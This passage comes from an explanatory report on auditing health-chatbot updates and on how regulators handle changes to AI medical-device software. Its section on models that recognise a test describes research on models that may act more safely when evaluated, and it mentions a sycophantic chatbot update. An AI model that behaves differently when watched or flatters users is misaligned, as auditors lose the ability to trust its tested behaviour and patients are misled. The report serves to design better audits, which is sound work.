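5. **Blind the physicians.** Removing the model's name is not enough. In ChatGPT, 37% of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers to Pu and colleagues' questions contained emojis, and none of GPT-5.4's did. Physicians should therefore judge safety from plain text. Other raters can assess the layout separately, since patients do see it.
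6. **Publish within weeks.** One week for running the cases, two for grading and one for analysis would put the results out a month after release. At OpenAI's recent pace, the version would then have about six weeks left as the default. The auditor should report dangerous failures to the developer at once.
7. **Replace some cases and keep a fixed core.** The auditor might retire and publish 100 cases each round and write 100 new ones. Both versions answer all the cases, old and new. If the new version does much better on the core than on equally difficult new cases, and the old version did not, the core may have leaked into its training data.

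Graders, as well as models, can change between rounds. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts, written to provoke harmful answers, to four models and later to their successors. Seventeen people rated the first round and twelve rated the second, without knowing which model had written which answer. If the second group was stricter, the newer models would look worse than they were. Mixing some of the previous round's answers into the new batch would reveal a change in strictness.

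The auditor should also publish every individual rating. Ford and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to text prompts slightly less often than GPT-4o, but the rates elsewhere in their paper are 4.3% for GPT-4o and 26.2% for GPT-5, a sixfold rise. With the individual ratings, readers could recount the harmful answers and resolve the contradiction.

### When the old version has gone

Developers keep old versions available for only a short time, which varies by version. In August 2026, ChatGPT still offered GPT-5.3 Instant, three months after it had stopped being the default, but no longer offered GPT-5.4 Thinking. Of the two, Pu and colleagues could therefore test only GPT-5.3 Instant with ChatGPT Health.

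An auditor can prepare for the withdrawal of older versions by testing every version while it is new and storing all the answers. Physicians can then grade a withdrawn version's stored answers together with the new version's, although nobody can test the withdrawn version on newly written cases. Including one downloadable model in every round also helps. Its weights never change, so if its score on the core cases moves by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the grading or the procedure.

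Without these steps, a repeated test can mix the effects of several changes. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* reused 90 prompts from a 2023 study that asked chatbots to write health disinformation, such as claims that vaccines cause autism. The researchers gave the prompts to six current chatbots over four days in November 2025. In 2023 the testers reached Claude through Poe, another company's website, but in 2025 they used Anthropic's own. Any change in Claude's results could come from the new model, the new website or both.

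### Changes that nobody announces

In July 2023, users first saw strong evidence of silent changes to AI models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which many users knew only as "GPT-4". In the first edition of the paper, they asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

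All 500 numbers in the original paper's test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither could really tell whether a number was prime. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the original paper contained no evidence of a loss of ability.

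Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers of their own, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's partly because they drew from all non-primes, half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise as non-prime. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers without small factors, which are hard to recognise.

A medical audit can have the same problem. If every case is an emergency, a version that tells everyone to go to hospital gets a perfect score, and a later version that can distinguish a heart attack from a pulled muscle may score lower.

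The criticism also applies to the paper's programming test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With those removed, 70% worked, so the programs themselves had improved. But an update that changes formatting could break hospital software that expects answers in a fixed format.

On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

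Changes can also affect the public product alone. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots supported pseudo-scientific claims. The default Grok chatbot on X went from strong support to almost none in three months, but its score through the programming interface stayed at 75, so an auditor testing only through that interface would have missed the change.

### Testing whether it is still the same model

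Auditors can check for silent changes between rounds without using any medical cases. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example from January and from March. For each pair of answers, they count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of one). They then calculate:

distance = average match within January + average match within March − 2 × average match between January and March

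Suppose two answers from the same month match at 12 positions on average. If the model has not changed, a January answer and a March answer should also match at about 12, which gives a distance of 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the auditor randomly shuffles the answers between the two months many times and counts how often the distance is at least 6.

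With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that a supplier had compressed a model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had released.

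Other methods need more access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires the auditor to have its own copy of the model, which rules out ChatGPT. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of extra training, but only if the service returns the probability the model assigned to each token.

The test can miss a change because it examines only the chosen prompts, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns in its study of companies that resell access to well-known models. An update that altered only answers about suicide could go undetected if all the prompts were about history, so a few should be medical. The test can also raise false alarms. With the usual threshold of 0.05, weekly checks on an unchanged model would produce two or three a year. Even a real change may be harmless, so after a positive result auditors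 should repeat the check and, if the difference persists, rerun the core medical cases.

### The app and the programming interface

Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the apps with the programming interface for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using nine mostly non-medical tests. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the interface. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so a tester who used the interface for the old version and the app for the new one could miss all of the improvement between releases. The team tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding published copies of their system prompts and changing the settings, but this did not reliably close the gap.

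Testing both versions through the interface can also mislead. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the interface. With GPT-5, the app behaved somewhat worse than the interface. An audit run only through the interface would therefore greatly overstate the improvement that ChatGPT's users experienced between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

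The practical approach is to run all the cases through the interface and a smaller set through the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues have released a free tool that automatically types questions into chatbot websites. They sent at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the sites' bot defences. At that rate, running 200 cases five times on each of two versions would take 40 hours.

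### Models that recognise a test

A model might answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with an area under the curve above 0.7 (0.5 would be chance). This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about the difference, but not that the models use it to give safer answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that different tests of this ability measure partly different things, so a low score on one of them would not show that a model can't recognize when it is being tested.

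Auditors can make it harder for the model to recognize a test by writing cases as patients write, with typing errors, missing facts and no lettered options. They can also give each case in two forms, one like an exam question and one like an ordinary message. If the new version is safer than the old one only in the exam form, the improvement may not reach patients. Test recognition is just one possible reason for such a gap, since the wording of a case affects triage answers anyway. Whatever the cause, the ordinary form is the better guide to real use.

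A developer could also recognise an auditor who has a special account and, in principle, give that account a better model or stricter filters. To guard against this, the auditor can buy a few ordinary subscriptions under other names, send some of the same cases through them and use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the answers with those from the special account.

### Who could run it, and who would pay

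A university, medical society, consumer organisation or group of hospitals could run the audit, as could the outside auditors that six AI companies have promised the White House they will hire. The auditor needs:

- the old version for at least a few weeks after the new one comes out
- a programming interface that reproduces the public product, including its system prompt, filters and health features
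- permission to question the app automatically
- a dated list of every change, including changes to prompts and routing
- a promise that the developer will not keep the test cases or train on them.

Developers have little reason to offer all of this voluntarily. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require an interface that reproduces the public product, because otherwise outsiders have to leave the assessment of consumer health chatbots to their makers.

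Hospitals are probably the best source of money, since they need the results and have no product to sell, but a hospital that has already bought a chatbot may not want to learn that it is dangerous. Universities can pay for single audits, as a research centre at Wake Forest University did for the one in *BMJ Open*, but grants rarely cover five rounds a year indefinitely.

Developers could also pay, provided that they can't influence the result. They could contribute to a common fund whose administrators choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee in advance. The developer would have a week to point out factual errors but could not delay publication. Physicians who advise a developer should not grade its models. This rule would exclude the more than 260 physicians in OpenAI's network from audits of ChatGPT. Commercial auditors need similar scrutiny. Ford and colleagues work for Appen, which sells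 training data to AI developers, so some of the companies it tests may be its customers.

### What the report must disclose

Medical journals already have reporting guidelines for this kind of work, and the right one depends on the design.

| Guideline | Type of study |
|---|---|
| CHART | Researchers question a chatbot and grade its health advice |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Other medical studies that use language models |
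| DECIDE-AI | Early tests of a decision-support tool in clinical care |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of an AI tool |

All four reporting guidelines require authors to identify the model, according to Bin Tareaf and colleagues. CHART fits this audit best. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) developed it with the help of 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others, and describe it in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. Its 12 items include the model's identity, how the team wrote its prompts, the dates and places of the queries, the standard for a good answer and the number of responses. The *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram* also covers every author's conflicts of interest, the funders' role, the protocol, and where readers can find the data and code. An auditor comparing versions should also report the reason for choosing the baseline,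 the cases replaced since the last round and any change of graders.

Many studies omit basic details needed to repeat them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* examined 246 studies in radiology. All of them named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% the date of access and 41.1% the full prompts. If a paper names only "GPT-4" and gives no date, nobody can repeat its test, because that name covered several versions. Journal editors could fix this by refusing to send papers without these details for review.

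### The cost of one round

Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 cases through the programming interface, five times on each of two versions, which gives 10,000 answers. Running 200 of the cases through the app in the same way adds 2,000. If two physicians each spent three minutes reading every answer, the round would take 1,200 hours of physician time.

An automated grader can reduce the number of answers physicians have to read. Suppose that 6% of the old version's answers and 4.8% of the new version's are unsafe, and that the grader flags all the unsafe answers and 2% of the safe ones. It would flag about 730 of the 10,000 interface answers. Physicians would read those and 470 chosen at random from the rest, for a total of 1,200. They would read the same proportion of the app's answers, which comes to 240.

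| Task | Arithmetic | Physician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers from the interface | 1,200 × 2 physicians × 3 minutes | 120 |
| Reading answers from the app | 240 × 2 physicians × 3 minutes | 24 |
| Settling disagreements | 15% of 1,440 × 3 minutes | 11 |
| Replacing cases | 100 × (30 minutes to write + 2 × 10 to check) | 83 |
| Total | | 238 |

Auditing one version would take about 240 hours and cost about $36,000 at $150 an hour. Twenty hospitals could share the work by contributing 12 hours each. With a new version every ten weeks, a year's audits of one product would take about 1,240 hours, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time physician's working year. Writing the first 1,000 cases would take another 830 hours.

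The reading time is the least certain figure. If each answer takes six minutes instead of three, the total rises to about 390 hours. The saving depends on the grader catching nearly all the dangerous answers. If physicians find no unsafe answers among the 470 passed answers they read, then by the rule of three, the unsafe rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or roughly 60 of all the interface answers the grader passed. Physicians would have to read more of the passed answers to tighten that limit.

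## What medical-device regulators require when software changes

Unlike outside auditors, regulators can keep a changed medical device off the market until its manufacturer shows that it is still safe. This power covers only medical devices, and whether a general chatbot counts as one is a separate legal question. But hospitals already use many AI programs that do count, such as software that checks brain scans for bleeding, and the rules for updating them show how regulators can make a developer back up a claim about a new version.

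A regulator authorises a device as it exists at the time of review. A hip implant stays the same afterwards, but a manufacturer can replace software overnight, and some software can alter itself. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a review of thirty years of American devices, warns that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed. Repeating the full review after every change would delay improvements for patients, but without any further review, the authorisation would soon describe a version no longer in use.

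### Locked, updated and continuously learning software

Locked software does not change until the manufacturer replaces it. When the American rules on planned changes became final in 2024, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

Periodically updated software is a series of locked versions. The manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model, tests it and releases it, perhaps once a year. ChatGPT's models follow the same pattern, since their weights stay fixed between releases.

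Continuously learning software changes itself during use, without anyone approving each change. A program that predicts sepsis might adjust itself every night to the patients its hospital treated that day. Two hospitals that bought the same product would soon have different versions, and neither would match the one the manufacturer tested.

Software that learns continuously changes as it processes new data, but a locked model stays the same however many scans it reads. Arguments for looser rules sometimes blur this distinction. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article in favour of authorising changes in advance, says that AI models evolve as they encounter new data, which is not true of locked models. A locked model may still become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change. Retraining can correct this, so refusing all updates would not keep a device safe.

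### When a change needs a new American submission

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, has three main routes to market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk takes the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

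The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must make a new submission before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or any major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule, and FDA still lists it as final.

The rule covers improvements as well as declines. A manufacturer that changes its software to significantly improve patients' outcomes will probably need a new submission, even if its test results are good, because the rule depends on what the change could do. If a manufacturer announces that an update has made its device much safer, a buyer can ask for the number of the new submission or of the plan that made one unnecessary.

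FDA recommends working through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the manufacturer documents it and probably needs no submission.
2. Does the change only bring the software back to the specification that FDA last cleared? Documentation is normally enough here too.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new submission.
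4. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? Again, the manufacturer probably needs a new submission.

FDA gives hypothetical examples of software changes that do and do not require a new submission. In one, a laboratory program reads the specimen label "12345%678" as "12345", which could assign one patient's results to another. Correcting this requires no new submission, because the cleared specification already described how to handle invalid characters. Adding a new measurement to a brain-wave monitor does require one, because an error in the measurement could lead to a wrong diagnosis. So does loosening the limit on how far a surgical robot's instrument may move after a fault, even though the manufacturer's analysis found the looser limit safe.

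Retraining an AI model will usually raise the fourth question, since the purpose is to change how well the model performs. FDA also warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a submission even if the manufacturer claims exactly the same performance.

The manufacturer must compare each new version with the device as FDA last cleared it. Because this baseline stays fixed, the comparison includes the combined effect of small losses from successive updates.

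Quality-system rules require the manufacturer to review, approve and document every design change, even one that needs no submission, and to show the records to an FDA inspector who asks for them. Since 2 February 2026 those rules have been based on ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers. FDA considers the old and new rules substantially similar, but in a note on *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance for changes in general, it encourages manufacturers to check the current rules.

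### Authorising changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its model four times a year could need four submissions a year under the ordinary rule. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without new submissions if it follows the plan.

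FDA first proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 through section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). Under that section, FDA can accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get an unsafe or ineffective device authorised by promising to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

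Section 515C also allows only the version that FDA reviewed to serve as a predicate, not versions the manufacturer later made under the plan. Without this limit, a competitor could get clearance by matching a version that FDA had never examined, and the competitor's own updates could then serve as predicates for another company's device. An updated version can become a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

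FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. In August 2025, FDA replaced it with an edition that calls for the same three parts. The guidance covers devices with AI. As of May 2026, FDA had only draft guidance on these plans for devices in general.

#### The description of modifications

The first part lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the 2024 edition, FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, "retrain the model on new scans from the same types of scanner to raise sensitivity" could be acceptable, but "improve the model" would be too vague.

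A plan may cover retraining to improve performance, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another make of scanner), or use in a particular group of patients within the population FDA has already authorised. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or the software will make each change. FDA will consider plans for automatic changes but suggests limiting their extent.

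#### The modification protocol

The protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. The table applies the protocol's four components to an invented program that looks for bleeding in head scans.

| Component | What the manufacturer sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where new data will come from, how to establish the right answers, and how to keep test data away from the developers | Scans from twelve hospitals, with three radiologists deciding whether each scan shows bleeding |
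| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Retraining starts after 20,000 new scans, and the model's structure stays the same |
| Performance | Measures, thresholds, number of cases and statistical tests | The update must find more bleeds without too many more false alarms |
| Updates | How the new version reaches users, what they learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it | Hospitals receive the test results two weeks before the update and can return to the old version |

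The test data should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply the training data. Otherwise a model could score well by learning patterns specific to one hospital's scanners. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

The manufacturer should compare each update with both the original device and the most recent version, because comparing it only with the original could miss the loss of a later improvement that users had come to rely on. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will check high-risk patient groups and prevent a gain on one measure from causing an unacceptable loss on another.

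If an update fails a criterion and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and must not release the update. The protocol has to state this commitment in advance.

The last component covers what happens after release. FDA asks how the manufacturer will track injuries by version and notice worse performance in particular groups, and whether it can restore an earlier version. It also asks whether anyone will tell patients already assessed by the old version if the update would give them a different result.

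#### The impact assessment

The third part describes the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. If a plan allows both retraining the model and using a new make of scanner, each change might work well alone, but the retrained model might do badly on images from the new scanner. The assessment has to cover that combination and explain how the tests would reveal a problem.

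### An update that passes one test and fails another

Suppose the head-scan program moves scans that seem to show bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list. It flags 88% of scans with bleeding (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 92% of scans without bleeding unflagged (its specificity). The manufacturer wants to catch more bleeds, but radiologists will start to ignore the program if it raises too many false alarms.

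The authorised plan allows retraining and sets two criteria, each with a 95% confidence interval:

- Sensitivity must rise compared with the original version, and the whole interval for the change must lie above zero.
- Specificity must stay above a fixed floor of 90%, and the whole interval must lie above that floor.

The plan also fixes the test set at 400 scans with bleeding and 1,600 without. After retraining, the manufacturer gets these results.

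| Measure | Original version | Update | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 352 of 400 (88.0%) | 374 of 400 (93.5%) | Gain of 2.5 to 8.5 points | Pass |
| Specificity | 1,472 of 1,600 (92.0%) | 1,456 of 1,600 (91.0%) | 89.6% to 92.4% | Fail |

The update found 30 bleeds that the original had missed and missed 8 that the original had found. By the formula for paired results used earlier, the gain is 5.5 points, plus or minus 3.0, which is clearly above zero. For specificity, the margin of error is:

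1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,600) = 0.014, or 1.4 points

The measured specificity of 91.0% is above the 90% floor, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 89.6%, so the update fails. If the plan had required only "specificity of at least 90%", without mentioning the interval, the same update would have passed. Anyone reviewing a plan should check whether the floor applies to the measured figure or to the lower end of the interval.

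The manufacturer cannot release the update under the plan because FDA agreed to a different trade-off between missed bleeds and false alarms. The manufacturer might reasonably find the rule too strict. If 50 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, the update would flag nearly three more of those 50 and raise about ten more false alarms, which many radiologists would accept. The manufacturer could make a new submission and argue that the extra false alarms are worthwhile.

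The manufacturer could also change the program. Such software typically gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the program to miss some bleeds. The adjusted update might flag 92% of bleeds and leave 92% of the other scans unflagged, which could satisfy both criteria. The plan would have to allow changes to the threshold, and the manufacturer would have to choose the new one without looking at the test scans.

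The manufacturer could also run a larger test. If it had tested about 3,200 scans without bleeding and again measured 91.0%, the lower end of the interval would have been just above 90%. It should choose the number of scans before testing, because a manufacturer that keeps adding scans until an update passes will eventually pass some updates that should fail.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. An update whose true specificity is exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of meeting this criterion by luck. If the manufacturer builds ten such updates and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 22% (1 − 0.975^10). FDA permits a second test when the failure has a cause outside the plan, such as a fault that corrupted the test images. A plan should also state how many attempts the manufacturer may make and require it to report all of them.

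### What falls outside a plan

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA believes that most changes to the stated conditions or patients would be too hard to judge in advance. Several of its invented examples concern updates that went well but still need a new submission:

- A hospital monitor detects when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, the manufacturer notices that it can also predict instability before it starts. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a submission.
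- A program helps family doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows more smartphone cameras, but not heat-sensing cameras. It also does not allow a version for patients, who could misunderstand a result that a doctor would question.
- A program recommends settings for a breathing machine. The manufacturer makes a planned change but has to use a different way of establishing the right answers from the one in the protocol. The change was in the plan but the method was not, so the manufacturer probably needs a new submission.

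FDA's guidance is only advice, but a device that departs from its authorised plan will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law. FDA can then seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### Whether a chatbot's retraining would fit

A manufacturer could write a plan for a chatbot with a narrow job, such as one that asks a clinic's patients about their symptoms and recommends one of four levels of care, from rest at home to an ambulance. Sensitivity would be the share of emergencies that the chatbot sends to hospital, and specificity would be the share of other cases that it does not. Physicians would write the test cases and agree on the correct answers beforehand. The plan could then require fewer missed emergencies and a minimum specificity, as for the head scans.

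A general chatbot is much harder to cover with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) than software that reads head scans. FDA wants manufacturers to check that an update still meets the specifications it was not supposed to change, and head-scan software has few of these. Retraining a chatbot can affect its advice on drug doses, its replies to people with delusions, and subjects that nobody thought to test. A PCCP built on the tests that OpenAI required in April 2025 would have allowed the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

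If the protocol names an automated grader for the chatbot's answers and the supplier withdraws that version, the manufacturer has to switch to another. This resembles the breathing-machine example, in which a new way of establishing the right answers took the change outside the plan. A manufacturer could avoid this by using a downloadable grader and having physicians check its grades at each update.

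Many firms would also build their devices on a model rented from a company such as OpenAI or Google. These firms do not retrain the model themselves, so they cannot describe the new training data or keep their test cases out of it. They could use a downloadable model, or sign a contract that keeps one version available for several years, and make a new submission when they switch. That would be slower than updating every ten weeks, but the firm would know which version it was selling.

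The FDA has been discussing these problems since at least November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting. That meeting covered generative AI devices, from evidence before release to monitoring afterwards. In November 2025 the committee discussed generative AI for mental health. The meetings produced advice but no binding rules.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, evidence before release and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would rate each device on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A program that drafts a leaflet for a nurse to check would rate low on both, while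 one that orders drugs by itself would rate high.

The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two scales but wants FDA to apply them only to software that is legally a device. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

The two scales could help FDA decide how much evidence an update needs, but they do not solve the problem of describing the update in advance. For a general chatbot, it would be safer to treat each new underlying model as a new device and to reserve plans for smaller changes, such as an updated list of drug interactions.

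### The European Union

In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices deal mainly with notified bodies, organisations that governments appoint to check products. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers need the notified body's approval for changes to the highest-risk devices that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For the other devices a notified body oversees, manufacturers must tell it about substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices, and it decides whether it needs to check them.

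The regulation also makes versions easier to trace. Every device has an identification code, and software needs a new one when a modification, such as a new or altered algorithm, changes its original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. Minor revisions, such as bug fixes and security patches, need only a new production number. If ChatGPT had followed this system, the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant would probably have needed a new code, even though OpenAI kept the name.

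For high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, Article 43(4) of the AI Act of 2024 also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose.

Planned changes can therefore avoid a new assessment, much as they do under an American plan. Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The article mentions only these systems, but the definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes to other systems.

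The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no equivalent to this exemption, so a planned change that needs no new assessment under the AI Act might still need a notified body's approval under the Regulation. A manufacturer with an American PCCP cannot assume that it covers Europe.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices also do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028. In December 2025 it also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI. Manufacturers planning a device for 2028 need to track both proposals, but as of December 2026 the Medical Device Regulation is still the main law on changes to their software.

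### Britain, Japan and shared principles

In 2023, the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), agreed with the FDA and Health Canada on guiding principles for PCCPs. Under these principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, match the level of risk, be based on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the device's whole life. The principles are not law, and a manufacturer must still follow the ordinary British rules on changes. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials at an October 2026 conference in Boston discussed rules better suited to generative AI.

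Japan has had a legal system for planned improvements since September 2020, more than two years before section 515C. Under this system, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), the authorities review a manufacturer's plan for future changes. The manufacturer then only has to notify them before each change, instead of applying for a new approval. These notices give the regulator a list of the changes and a chance to ask questions. American law requires no such notice for an update that follows the manufacturer's plan.

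The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has finalised a document on these plans. It contains principles for regulators and the main elements of a manufacturer's plan, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The document covers only their use for software, as the insurer Medmarc notes in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The principles are not binding until countries adopt them in their own rules.

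### How manufacturers use plans

Most new AI devices in the United States still lack a plan for software changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%). Fifteen were in radiology, where a model's output is often easy to compare with an expert's reading, four were in neurology and three were in anaesthesiology.

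The low share does not show that manufacturers dislike plans. FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so nearly all these manufacturers had just a draft to follow when they prepared their submissions. Some devices may also rarely need retraining. Figures for 2025 and 2026 would be a better guide to demand.

The same study found that only 77 of the 168 public summaries (45.8%) gave any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 (15.5%) gave race or ethnicity. A manufacturer may promise in its plan to retrain and test its model on representative patients, but outsiders cannot judge the result without knowing who was in the original data.

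The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance an update must reach and how users will hear about it. Manufacturers can withhold trade secrets, so they might disclose in a summary that an update must meet a specificity threshold without giving its value.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* is a rare published account of an update made under a plan. The update was to Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The paper reports that the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers made sure that no patient appeared in both the training and test data, and checked that the update was no worse than the previous version in particular groups of patients.

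The two kinds of check complement each other. Suppose the target for sensitivity is 80% and the current version reaches 90%. An update that reaches 82% would meet the target, but it would miss almost twice as many cases (18% instead of 10%). Comparing the two versions would expose the decline.

Much less is known about how often anyone outside the company checks an update after release. Researchers can count plans from public summaries, but not the updates that manufacturers later make under them. FDA can inspect the records, and a later submission for the same device should summarise earlier updates. But FDA does not intend to reassess whether updates that followed the plan were adequate.

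FDA also issued draft guidance in 2025 on AI devices over their whole life cycle. *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in healthcare, says the guidance discusses monitoring plans to detect changes in patients' data and respond to safety problems in use. A hospital should not assume that such monitoring is happening. It can ask the manufacturer for the authorised plan's version number, a history of updates, and the test results for the version it is about to install.

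### Faster improvements or weaker scrutiny

The case for plans is that delay can harm patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that without plans, reviews could hold up useful improvements. Suppose hospitals that use the head-scan program together see 2,000 patients with bleeding a month, and an update would flag an additional 4% of them. A six-month wait for authorisation would leave 480 scans lower on the list than they should be, so radiologists would read them later.

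PCCPs can also make testing more honest, because the manufacturer has to set its thresholds before retraining. OpenAI's announcements have no such constraint. In this respect, a well-written PCCP is stricter than anything general chatbot developers have promised for their medical answers.

The case against plans is that FDA approves a method without seeing its results. The manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether the product has passed, even though it has a financial interest in releasing the update. An honest manufacturer can also make mistakes, such as putting scans from the same patient in both the training and the test data. A reviewer might notice this in a new submission, but under a plan there may be no outside review until an inspection or an injury.

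A threshold can also become outdated. A specificity of 90% may be acceptable when competing products reach 88%, but not three years later when they reach 97%. FDA asks how manufacturers will keep their data in line with current patients and medical practice, but it does not set an expiry date for plans. A fixed expiry date, perhaps after three years, would force FDA and the manufacturer to reconsider the thresholds.

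How much scrutiny is lost depends on what manufacturers would do without a plan. A plan removes an independent check if they would otherwise send every update to FDA. But they might instead leave an ageing model in place to avoid the paperwork, in which case a plan gives patients a better-tested device than they would have had. Both probably happen, and the available figures do not show which is more common.

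For narrow devices with measurable outputs, plans seem worth having, but manufacturers should publish the results of each update. FDA may already have the authority to require this. Section 515C lets it require the labelling users need to use a device safely and effectively as the device changes. FDA could ask for the current sensitivity and specificity, the number of test cases and the change from the previous version. The manufacturer of the head-scan program has to calculate these figures anyway, so publishing them would take one more page.

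## The law on safety claims for chatbots that are not medical devices

The rules on changing medical devices apply to almost none of the chatbots that the public uses. After the FDA published its discussion paper in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. OpenAI can therefore replace the model behind ChatGPT without showing a device regulator how the new one handles questions about chest pain. But it still needs evidence for what it tells the public about the change, because advertising law covers health claims about any product.

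### Why general chatbots escape device review

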